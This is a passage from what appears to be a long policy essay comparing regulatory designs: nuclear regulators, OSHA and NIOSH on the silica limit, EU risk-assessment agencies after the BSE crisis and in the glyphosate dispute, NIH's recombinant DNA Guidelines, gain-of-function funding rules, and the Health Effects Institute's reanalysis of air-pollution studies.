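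This is stronger evidence of harm from a dual mandate than the cooling dispute, where no accident followed. But Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the industry ministry and was supposed to check NISA's work, had guidelines saying that plants did not have to plan for a long power failure. That supports Carrigan's doubts about blaming the accident on competing missions. The engineers in the companies, the ministry and the advisory bodies knew one another and had often shared the same assumptions for years, which moving NISA to another ministry would not have changed.

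In 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry but independent of it. In 2014 the authority absorbed the government's technical institute for nuclear safety, so Japan, like the United States, ended up with research and regulation in one agency and promotion elsewhere.

By the end of 2025 Japan had restarted only 14 reactors. Devanney blames the authority's narrow mandate, but courts and local governments also blocked restarts. The authority had approved two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the country's largest plant, in 2017, but neither was running at the end of 2025. The authority caused part of that delay by barring the plant from operating after security failures, but the plant also had to wait for the local governor's consent. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that the shutdown caused more deaths than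 the accident, because higher electricity prices discouraged people from heating their homes.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, also has a dual mission to promote and control nuclear technology (Law and Ho, 2023, *Can a dual mandate be a model*). It helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects them to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It does not license reactors, and most of its safety standards are voluntary.

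Promotion has a purpose here that it lacked at the AEC. A government can refuse international inspectors, and help with reactors, medicine or farming gives it a reason to admit them. But the same help may bring a country closer to a bomb. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries receiving the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries that already wanted weapons may have sought more help, so the correlation does not prove that the help caused them to pursue weapons.

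### The NRC since 2024

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to help civilian nuclear power spread while still protecting the public. Congress had done the opposite with the aviation regulator in 1996, when it removed a duty to promote aviation. By February 2026 the NRC (2026) described its work as including "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society".

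President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, decide on new reactors by fixed deadlines and speed up reviews of designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, the first such dismissal in the NRC's history. Geiger reports that the agency also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff that year, including many senior technical experts.

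The White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before the public can see them, and the president settles any disagreement between them. In *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), three current officials, speaking anonymously, say the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators in 2025 that an Energy Department lawyer had suggested the NRC would "rubber-stamp" reactors approved by the Energy and Defense departments. Someone familiar with the meeting disputed this, saying the lawyer had proposed simultaneous reviews.

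The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects the charge that the agency has lost its independence. "Independence does not mean isolation", he said in June 2026 (Acharya, 2026). Some of the changes are easy to defend. A rule from October 2026 lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must explain how their own design differs, and the NRC still judges the design's safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The AEC's regulators had also depended on data from reactor developers. Whether the NRC can demand more tests when the data are poor matters more than where the data come from.

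Critics worry more about the NRC's proposal on radiation. Plants must currently keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even when they are already below the legal limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace this principle with set actions for different dose levels. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Nieh as saying the change only removes ambiguity. But the Energy Department had dropped the principle in January, and Camacho cites a memo in which the department said this would help its discussions with the NRC. In September Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray (2026), senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, asked it to show how 27 sets of rule changes would together affect safety.

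The NRC kept its research office in a 2026 reorganisation and gave it responsibility for technical training as well, according to the agency's *Changes Ahead*. However, a rule published in November would end the safeguards committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. In the 1960s that committee had pressed the AEC for years to do the research on emergency cooling. The rule will take effect in February 2027 unless serious objections force the NRC to withdraw it. It would save 73,100 hours of work, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter that welcomes the change.

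Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the overhaul an experiment to test whether regulation was what stopped companies from building reactors. He thinks cheap natural gas and a lack of finance mattered more. On 9 November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, the third advanced reactor project it had cleared that year. The NRC had finished the safety review a month early, but Dow said it had not yet decided whether to build the plant, according to August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*.

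## Separate institutes for assessing risk, from 1970

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of December 1970 split responsibility for safety at work between two new agencies, four years before Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Department of Labor, writes binding standards, inspects workplaces and fines employers. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in the health department, does research and recommends standards. Unlike the nuclear regulator, which got its own research office, OSHA was supposed to get much of its science from another department. NIOSH recommended a limit on silica dust in 1974, and OSHA adopted it in 2016.

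### Two agencies in two departments

The Act required the health department to determine, for each dangerous substance, how much exposure a worker could have without any damage to health. NIOSH does this work, and the U.S. Code requires it to send each recommended standard to the Secretary of Labor immediately. The Secretary can adopt the standard, change it or take no action. NIOSH's researchers can enter workplaces and question workers, but the institute can't order an employer to change anything. Its director serves a six-year term, though the health secretary can end it early.

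For its first two years OSHA could adopt existing standards without the usual hearings, and in 1971 it adopted hundreds of them. Its silica limits were equivalent to about 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air in most industries and 250 in construction. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2018) traces these limits to a 1929 government study of granite cutters in Barre, Vermont. A later review pointed out that the limit proposed in that study had not been found to prevent lung disease from silica.

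### What silica does to the lungs

Silica is the main ingredient of sand and a large part of many rocks, bricks and concretes. Cutting, grinding or blasting these materials releases a fine dust. The nose and airways trap the larger grains, but particles smaller than about five thousandths of a millimetre can reach the air sacs deep in the lungs. Scavenger cells called macrophages swallow the particles but can't dissolve them. The silica damages and often kills the cells, which release the particles and substances that cause inflammation. Other macrophages then swallow the particles.

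Over years this leaves hard nodules of scar tissue, usually 1 to 10 millimetres across. The disease, called silicosis, makes breathing steadily harder and has no cure. Sandblasters, who breathe very dusty air, can die of it after about ten years at work.

NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard . . . Occupational Exposure to Crystalline Silica* (1974) proposed a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over a working day. NIOSH relied mostly on evidence from Vermont's granite sheds, where the state had enforced dust control since 1937. By the 1950s few exposures there exceeded 5 million particles per cubic foot, and investigators had found only one case of silicosis, a doubtful one, among men who started work after 1937. Other researchers had compared the old particle counts with measurements by weight and found that 5 million particles of granite dust per cubic foot corresponded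 to roughly 50 micrograms of silica per cubic metre.

NIOSH acknowledged the weaknesses in this evidence. The newest Vermont study used better instruments, but its curves implied that 30 per cent of workers would have silicosis without breathing any dust. NIOSH thought existing equipment could meet the limit, but left the Labor Secretary to weigh feasibility.

### From recommendation to limit

| Date | Progress of the silica limit |
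|---|---|
| December 1974 | OSHA invites comments on NIOSH's recommendation |
| 1989 | OSHA updates hundreds of exposure limits in a single rule |
| 1992 | A federal appeals court strikes down the whole rule |
| 1997 | OSHA's staff start work on a separate silica standard |
| 2003 | A panel reviews the draft's effects on small businesses |
| February 2011 | OSHA sends a proposal to the White House |
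| September 2013 | OSHA publishes the proposal |
| March 2016 | OSHA issues the final rule, with a limit of 50 micrograms |
| December 2017 | A federal appeals court upholds the limit |

At first the delay looked likely to be short. ToxicDocs' *Status of Silica Standards* (1977), an industry memo, gave July 1977 as the best estimate for a proposal. The 1989 rule restated the existing limit of 100 micrograms in modern units, so it would not have brought in NIOSH's limit either. Both that rule and a proposal to lower the construction limit from 250 to 100 micrograms failed in 1992.

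By then it had also become much harder for OSHA to justify a new limit. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. OSHA now had to show that workers probably faced a significant risk under the existing limit and that a new limit would reduce that risk. The leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could reasonably count as significant and that one in a billion probably could not.

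OSHA must also show, industry by industry, that employers have the technology to meet a limit and can afford to use it. It has to estimate costs and benefits, sometimes consult a panel of small businesses, and let the White House review its draft. Opponents can cross-examine witnesses at public hearings and then sue. Judges look for "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most agencies face.

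NIOSH's 1974 document could not have met the benzene test by itself. It identified a level that should prevent silicosis, whereas OSHA had to estimate how many workers would fall ill at the level already allowed. OSHA later estimated that 45 years of exposure at 100 micrograms would cause 11 silicosis deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 7 at the new limit of 50 micrograms. Adding deaths from bronchitis, emphysema and similar diseases raised the figures to 85 and 44. The new limit still leaves a risk far above one in a thousand, but OSHA concluded that most industries could not reliably go lower.

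OSHA expected the silica rule to prevent 642 deaths a year, including deaths from lung cancer and kidney disease, at an annual cost of about $1 billion. A coalition of construction trade associations put the cost at $4.9 billion. Industry groups also pointed out that annual silicosis deaths had fallen by nearly 90 per cent between 1968 and 2010 under the old limits. Part of that fall occurred because fewer people worked in mines and heavy industry. The silicosis figures also exclude deaths from the other diseases, which account for much of OSHA's estimate.

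### How much delay did the split cause?

The silica standard took unusually long, but OSHA is slow in general. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that 58 major standards OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took 93 months on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

Having two agencies added some of this time. OSHA and NIOSH had sometimes separately assessed the risks of the same substance, such as hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer. OSHA officials thought that working together on these assessments could save several months per standard. By comparison, they estimated that a small-business panel added about eight months, and getting approval for a survey of employers took at least a year.

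The White House held the silica proposal for 921 days, about two and a half years. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2013), White House officials met about it ten times, mostly with industry representatives. In Safety+Health's *Washington Update*, Celeste Monforton, a public health lecturer who had followed the rule for years, said nobody seemed able to explain what had happened in that time.

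Nine of the 58 standards had deadlines from Congress or a court, and these took 55 months on average, so the other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. The deadlines probably don't explain the whole gap, since Congress tends to set them when a rule already has strong support, and it exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures. Even so, the gap is much larger than the several months that OSHA hoped to save by working with NIOSH.

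Like OSHA, the mine safety agency MSHA is part of the Labor Department and gets research from NIOSH. Courts judge its rules by a more lenient test, and its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year. Between 1987 and 2012 MSHA issued five emergency standards, and nobody challenged them in court. OSHA issued none in that period. But MSHA did not adopt the 50-microgram silica limit until 2024, eight years after OSHA, so an easier legal position was not enough to make it act.

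The split probably delayed the silica rule by between a few months and a few years, while law and politics account for most of the four decades. A single agency would still have faced the benzene ruling, the White House review and the lawsuits. However, separation made it easier for OSHA's leaders to put off acting on the recommendation. The 1970 Act set no deadline for answering NIOSH, whereas the Transportation Secretary has 90 days to reply to the accident investigators at the NTSB. In 1977 Congress gave the Labor Secretary 60 days to respond to NIOSH's recommendations on mining, but it never did the same for other workplaces.

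### Weinberg's "trans-science"

Better cooperation could not have settled every scientific argument about silica. Industry said that silica did no harm below a certain level of exposure, and that this threshold was above the new limit. OSHA admitted considerable uncertainty about whether a threshold existed. It relied on studies that found lung cancer risks at 36 and even 10 micrograms. In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit declined to decide which side was right and considered only whether OSHA's choice was reasonable.

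In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had called questions like this trans-scientific. They concern facts and can be stated in scientific language, but science cannot answer them. The necessary experiment may be impossibly large, or the event may be too rare to observe, as with some reactor accidents.

Weinberg's main example was low-dose radiation. Experiments suggested that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems, about one two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. He reported that an experiment would need about 8 billion mice to detect this increase at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

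The number is so large because, in a smaller experiment, chance variation would hide the effect of the radiation. Suppose one mouse in 20,000 has a particular mutation naturally, and an experimenter compares 4 billion irradiated mice with 4 billion unirradiated mice. Each group should have about 200,000 natural mutations, and radiation should add 1,000 to the first group. But chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 630 (the square root of 400,000), so the 1,000 extra mutations would only just stand out. With a million mice in each group, radiation would add a quarter of one mutation, while chance would typically make the counts differ by ten.

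The experimenter can irradiate mice much more heavily and extrapolate to lower doses, but then has to choose a curve relating dose to risk. Suppose a chemical gives 10 per cent of animals cancer at a dose of 100 units. If risk is proportional to dose, it is one in 1,000 at a dose of 1 unit. If risk rises with the square of the dose, it is one in 100,000. An experiment at high doses may not show which curve is right, but under the benzene ruling the choice could determine whether OSHA may regulate the chemical.

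Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where their science ended, and that the public had a right to take part in the rest of the debate. But that boundary can move. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that among about 310,000 nuclear workers, cancer deaths rose with dose even in those who had received less than about 10 rems in total. That is much lower than the doses in the old mouse experiments, though still far above 150 millirems.

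### The Red Book

Moving risk assessment to a separate institute does not remove the assessor's need to choose between curves. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, the 1983 report usually called the Red Book after its cover, made much the same point. The National Academies committee that produced it declined to recommend separate organisations. Industry groups had proposed a central panel of scientists to assess risks for all the regulators.

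The Red Book divided risk assessment into four steps, which most regulators still use in some form. For silica, hazard identification determines whether the dust causes disease. Dose-response assessment estimates how many people fall ill at each level of exposure, and exposure assessment estimates how much dust workers breathe. Risk characterisation combines these into a statement such as "11 deaths per 1,000 workers", with its uncertainties. In risk management, which follows, someone has to decide whether preventing those deaths justifies the cost.

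Every step of an assessment has gaps in the evidence, which assessors fill with assumptions. The committee worried that an official who wanted a particular result could pick convenient assumptions for each chemical. It proposed that the government write general guidelines in advance, covering for example which curve to use when the data supported more than one. Assessors could depart from the guidelines if they gave a scientific reason. Choosing the assumptions would still involve policy, but officials would choose openly and before they knew which company the choice would hurt.

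An official can formally follow the guidelines and still pressure scientists in the same agency. The committee's written assessments and outside reviews can expose this only if the agency's leaders release them. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, had withheld its experts' warning about the Fermi reactor.

### Europe after the BSE crisis

European governments set up the separate institutes for assessing risk that the Red Book had advised against, largely because of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease. Vets identified it in British cattle in 1986. The British agriculture ministry oversaw both the farming industry and much of food safety, and for years ministers assured the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new human disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which eventually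 killed 178 people in Britain.

A European Parliament inquiry also criticised the European Commission, the EU's executive, for putting the beef market ahead of public health. In 1997 the Commission removed its scientific committees on food from its agriculture department's control. In 2002 the EU went further and founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA assesses risks and publishes its opinions, while the Commission and national governments decide what to allow.

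Germany found BSE in its own cattle in November 2000, and two ministers resigned within weeks. In 2002 it set up two agencies. The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) evaluates dangers in food and chemicals, and ministers may not dictate its scientific conclusions. The Federal Office of Consumer Protection and Food Safety handles approvals and other decisions. Britain had instead given both jobs to a single Food Standards Agency in 2000, with advice from independent committees.

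The failures over BSE are better evidence against giving one agency the job of both promoting and regulating an industry than against combining risk assessment with regulation. An agriculture ministry that wanted to sell beef had a motive to play down the danger. A food regulator with no duty to farmers would not have had that motive, even if its scientists and decision-makers had shared an office.

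### The glyphosate dispute

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Germany was handling the EU's routine review of glyphosate, so the BfR wrote the first health assessment. The BfR found no convincing evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, and EFSA agreed in November 2015.

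The agencies answered somewhat different questions. IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer at any dose, while EFSA also considers how much of it people are likely to be exposed to. IARC relied on published evidence, including studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain ingredients besides glyphosate. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and used many unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for.

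They also read some of the same experiments differently. In several mouse studies, IARC looked for a trend, where tumours became more common as the dose rose. The BfR had at first relied on comparing each dose group with untreated mice, which can miss a gradual rise. When it checked the trends, it confirmed some of them but dismissed them for other reasons, such as very high doses and similar tumour rates in untreated mice from earlier experiments. The Red Book had recommended guidelines for judgements like these.

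Separating the BfR from politicians did little to protect its credibility, because critics were mainly worried about the companies' influence. In 2019 two researchers working for members of the European Parliament reported that about half of the BfR's text on published health studies came from the manufacturers' application. The BfR replied that it had checked the passages and that using them was normal practice. That year a European court ordered EFSA to release details of unpublished cancer studies. The EU also passed a law requiring companies to register safety studies before starting them, so that they can't quietly drop a study with unwelcome results. EFSA now publishes the studies that companies submit.

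In November 2017 countries with 65.7 per cent of the EU's population voted to renew the licence for five years, just over the 65 per cent they needed. Germany's agriculture minister cast the decisive vote over the environment minister's objection. EFSA again found no critical area of concern in 2023, but governments could not reach the required majority for or against renewal. The Commission then renewed the licence itself, until December 2033.

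In the United States one agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), both assesses pesticides and licenses them. It also concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected that part of its decision, partly because the EPA had not followed its own cancer guidelines. The American arrangement did not settle the dispute either, but written guidelines gave critics a definite standard to hold the agency to. Europe's arrangement made it clearer who had judged the science and who had made the political choice.

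### The cuts of 2025–26

A separate research institute has its own budget line, which makes it easier to cut without changing any safety rules. On 1 April 2025 the health department sent dismissal notices to nearly 900 people at NIOSH, the large majority of its staff. They included the mining researchers NIOSH had inherited from the Bureau of Mines.

The cuts soon affected enforcement. MSHA postponed its new silica limit for coal mines that month, partly because of the upheaval at NIOSH, which certifies the respirators and dust monitors that mines use. An appeals court had also just suspended the limit. In May, after a West Virginia miner sued, a federal judge ordered the government to restore NIOSH's lung screening for coal miners. The department took back about 300 employees around the same time. In January 2026 it revoked the remaining notices, but that did not automatically bring back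 people who had retired or found other work.

NIOSH has some legal protection because Congress created it by name. Under *29 USC 671*, the institute must exist within the health department and carry out the research duties in the 1970 Act. The department can shrink or reorganise it, but only Congress can abolish it.

The EPA's research arm, the Office of Research and Development, was closer to the Red Book's model. It belonged to the regulator but was separate from the offices that wrote rules. It had about 1,500 staff at the start of 2025. On 18 July the EPA announced that it would close the office and set up a smaller one under the agency's head. The EPA had already said it would move more than 130 scientists and technical staff to overdue reviews of chemicals and pesticides.

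There is a reasonable argument for putting scientists where regulators need them, and the Red Book's committee had complained that research did not match regulators' priorities. But scientists working on overdue applications have less time for long studies of dangers that no application yet covers. Those working directly under a political appointee may also find it harder to publish an unwelcome result.

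The EPA could go ahead because, ten days before the announcement, the Supreme Court had lifted an order blocking mass layoffs at the EPA, the health department and other agencies. The justices thought the president's general instruction to plan staff cuts was probably lawful. They did not rule on any agency's own plan, so opponents could still challenge the closure of the research office.

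## Research funders as rule-makers: gene splicing and car exhaust, from 1974

A government that pays for research can attach conditions to the money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) did this for gene splicing in 1976, four years after it stopped licensing vaccines. It could not fine or close a laboratory, but it paid for much of the American research in the field and could stop paying. A few years later, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to regulate car makers that distrusted its science, so the two sides agreed to jointly fund an institute whose findings both might accept.

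### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put the combined, or recombinant, DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium, which copied it while multiplying. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from SV40, the monkey virus that had contaminated polio vaccine. He postponed the experiment after colleagues pointed out that SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and that *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

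In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but there is no well-known case of anyone breaking the moratorium. It covered only a small part of the field, few laboratories could do the work, and everyone expected it to end soon.

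The letter also called for an international meeting, and about 150 people, mostly scientists, gathered in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The second was hard to apply because nobody had yet seen recombinant DNA harm anyone, so the estimates were largely guesses.

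### Two kinds of containment

NIH had set up an advisory committee in 1974, as Berg's letter had also asked. The committee worked intensively for a year and a half, according to Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar. The NIH director announced the resulting Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment. At P1, staff followed ordinary good practice, such as disinfecting their benches. P2 laboratories also restricted who could enter. At P3, fans drew air inward so that less could escape, and staff did risky steps inside safety cabinets. P4 laboratories were sealed and had airlocks, and staff changed their clothes and showered before leaving.

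Biological containment meant using bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, allowed K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades and did poorly in the human gut. EK2 strains had extra defects, and laboratory tests had to show that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the spliced DNA outside its special growing conditions. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, developed an EK2 strain that needed a chemical scarce in the gut to build its cell wall.

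Researchers could sometimes trade physical containment for biological containment, or the reverse. Someone splicing DNA from primates could use a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. Each kind also served as a backup for the other. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, and even with an EK2 strain, as many as 10,000 of them might be able to preserve the DNA. The laboratory had to keep those from escaping. The Guidelines banned a few experiments, including any deliberate release into the environment.

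Every institution that received NIH money for this work had to set up a local committee to check its laboratories. Each committee must now have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution to represent the local community, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

### Losing a grant

The only penalty for breaking the Guidelines was the loss of NIH funding, which could be severe for an academic. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his funding the next year. The case also shows the penalty's weakness, since NIH could act only after Cline had treated the patients.

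Other federal agencies adopted the Guidelines for the research they funded, but private companies did not have to follow them. Genentech, the first well-known gene-splicing company, opened in 1976, the same year the Guidelines came out. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies asked Congress to extend the rules to everyone, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills.

The bills failed partly because their supporters disagreed about who should be in charge. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission with a majority of non-scientists, and wanted to let towns set stricter rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already stopped some work at Harvard for several months and then written its own ordinance, which also covered companies. Universities and scientific societies wanted federal law to override such local rules, and they lobbied hard. Meanwhile, new evidence was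 making the research look safer. Kennedy dropped his bill in the autumn of 1977, and a narrower House bill died in 1978 without a floor vote.

Companies mostly followed the Guidelines anyway. They hired scientists from universities that already followed them, they wanted to avoid a new law, and a firm that ignored the rules would have had trouble defending itself in court after an accident. In 1980 NIH set up a voluntary scheme for companies to submit their plans to its committee. This was a reasonable substitute for binding rules while the firms were few and closely watched, but it gave NIH no way to deal with a firm that refused.

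### A funder judging its own field

NIH promoted biomedical research and was now also deciding how much to restrict it. Most members of its committee were scientists, and some did gene splicing themselves. Before the Guidelines came out, Curtiss, a committee member, said at a public hearing that people might think such researchers had a vested interest. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that he urged NIH to consult a wider range of people, and that other critics worried about research done without government funding. NIH published the Guidelines largely as its scientific advisers had recommended.

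The health secretary, Joseph Califano, dealt with part of this complaint when NIH revised the Guidelines in December 1978. He enlarged the committee to 25 members and appointed lawyers, ethicists and several known critics. Local committees had to include members from outside their institutions. The revised rules also covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH money for such work, even if a company had paid for the experiment.

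On the science, however, the revision favored the researchers. It lowered the containment required for many experiments and exempted others. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, it also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. But in 1982 the wider committee rejected a proposal from two of its own scientists to make the Guidelines voluntary.

### The experiments behind the relaxation

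British researchers fed E. coli K-12 to volunteers in the mid-1970s and found that it disappeared from the gut within days. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that adding a piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 cause an epidemic. A bacterium needs many traits working together to infect people and spread, and K-12 lacked most of them.

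NIH then ran a direct test. Working in a P4 laboratory, its scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin spliced the DNA of polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice, into K-12. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. In some related tests, the researchers injected mice with DNA containing two copies of the virus's genes joined end to end. This caused infections, though far less readily than the virus itself.

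Critics noted that these results covered one virus and one weakened strain. Rowe also belonged to the advisory committee, so a rule-maker helped produce the evidence for changing the rules. But the experiment could have produced results unfavorable to NIH, and other laboratories could check it. In January 1980 NIH moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of physical containment.

By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe and the committee was running out of things to do, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. It then spent decades reviewing proposed gene therapy trials, which the Food and Drug Administration also reviewed. In 2019 NIH ended this duplication and replaced the committee with one that advises on new technologies in general and does not approve individual experiments.

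The Guidelines themselves may soon go too. *NIH's Request for Comment (2026)*, published in August, proposed a broader policy for work with dangerous organisms and toxins, whether or not it involves recombinant DNA. An institution that took any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research, whoever paid for it. The policy would still not apply to laboratories with no NIH money, and NIH asked how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

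### Conditions on risky pathogen research

The government has also used funding to control experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In 2014 it paused new funding for some of this work on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017 and had the health department review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bans federal money for research that is likely to make an organism more harmful in any of seven broad ways and could have serious consequences for society. If a project only might do this, a new independent body must review it first. Researchers must state in writing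 whether their work falls into either category, and the body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Someone who fails to recognise and report banned research can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

The new body partly addresses the old complaint that funders judge their own field. But funding agencies will set it up, and it can only make recommendations to them.

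Universities that receive federal money must also report risky research funded by others. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for grants. Its drafters acknowledged that stopping all such research would require a new law. Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have the same gap, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close it.

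Scientists' main complaint is that the definitions are vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured tighter rules, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until they issue it and the review body exists.

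A vague condition on a grant can deter more research than a vague law. A prosecutor has to prove that someone broke the law, but a funding agency can turn down a doubtful proposal, and a university that depends on federal money has good reason not to submit one.

### An institute paid for by both sides

In 1977 Congress required car makers to test whether their vehicles' emissions harmed health. The EPA and the companies did not trust each other's research. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did little to advance understanding. In 2022 Daniel Greenbaum was president of the Health Effects Institute, a Boston non-profit that the EPA and the companies founded in 1980 to break this deadlock. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor.

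Traditionally the EPA paid half of the institute's costs and vehicle and engine makers paid the other half. Both had to agree on who joined the board, but the board appointed the scientific committees without consulting them. One committee chose studies through open competition, and a separate committee reviewed the results. The institute published all results, including findings of no effect, with the reviewers' commentary. Sponsors could suggest topics for its five-year plan but could not choose or supervise studies.

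The institute also takes no position on policy. Its board feared that if it called for a stricter limit, people would suspect that its later research was meant to justify that position.

### The reanalysis of 2000

In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel. It relied partly on two studies that had followed large groups of adults for years and compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities. One was a Harvard study of six cities, and the other used data from the American Cancer Society. Industry and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

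Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent check, and gave its analysts access to the data under a confidentiality agreement. The institute appointed nine experts to oversee the work, including Suresh Moolgavkar, who had published criticism of the evidence on particles. Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis, and the panel chose one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

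According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), auditors first compared the computer files with random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study. They found mistakes, including a programming error that had cut about 1 per cent of the observation time from the Six Cities study and the omission of 5,421 women's deaths from the Cancer Society study. Correcting such errors made little difference to the results. The original air measurements for the Cancer Society study no longer existed in auditable form, so Krewski's team built a new set from EPA databases and got essentially the same answer.

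The team then repeated the original calculations. The relative risk in the table is the death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted, after adjusting for age, smoking and other differences between people.

| | Six Cities | Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the study | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Difference in fine particles between the cleanest and dirtiest cities (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
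| Original relative risk | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk in the reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Reanalysis result per 10 micrograms | 1.14 | 1.07 |

The last row puts the studies on the same scale. Both used a model in which each extra microgram multiplies the death rate by a constant factor, so the Six Cities figure for 10 micrograms is 1.28 raised to the power 10/18.6, or 1.14. Both studies found higher death rates in dirtier cities, but the effect was about twice as large in one as in the other.

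Repeating a calculation does not test the method, so the team also tried many alternatives. Adding information on exercise, marriage and lung function changed the results little. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and, for other reasons, similar death rates. Allowing for this weakened the link between particles and deaths but did not remove it. Including sulphur dioxide, another product of burning fuel, also weakened it. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school. The institute's reviewers warned that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths.

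### From the reanalysis to air standards

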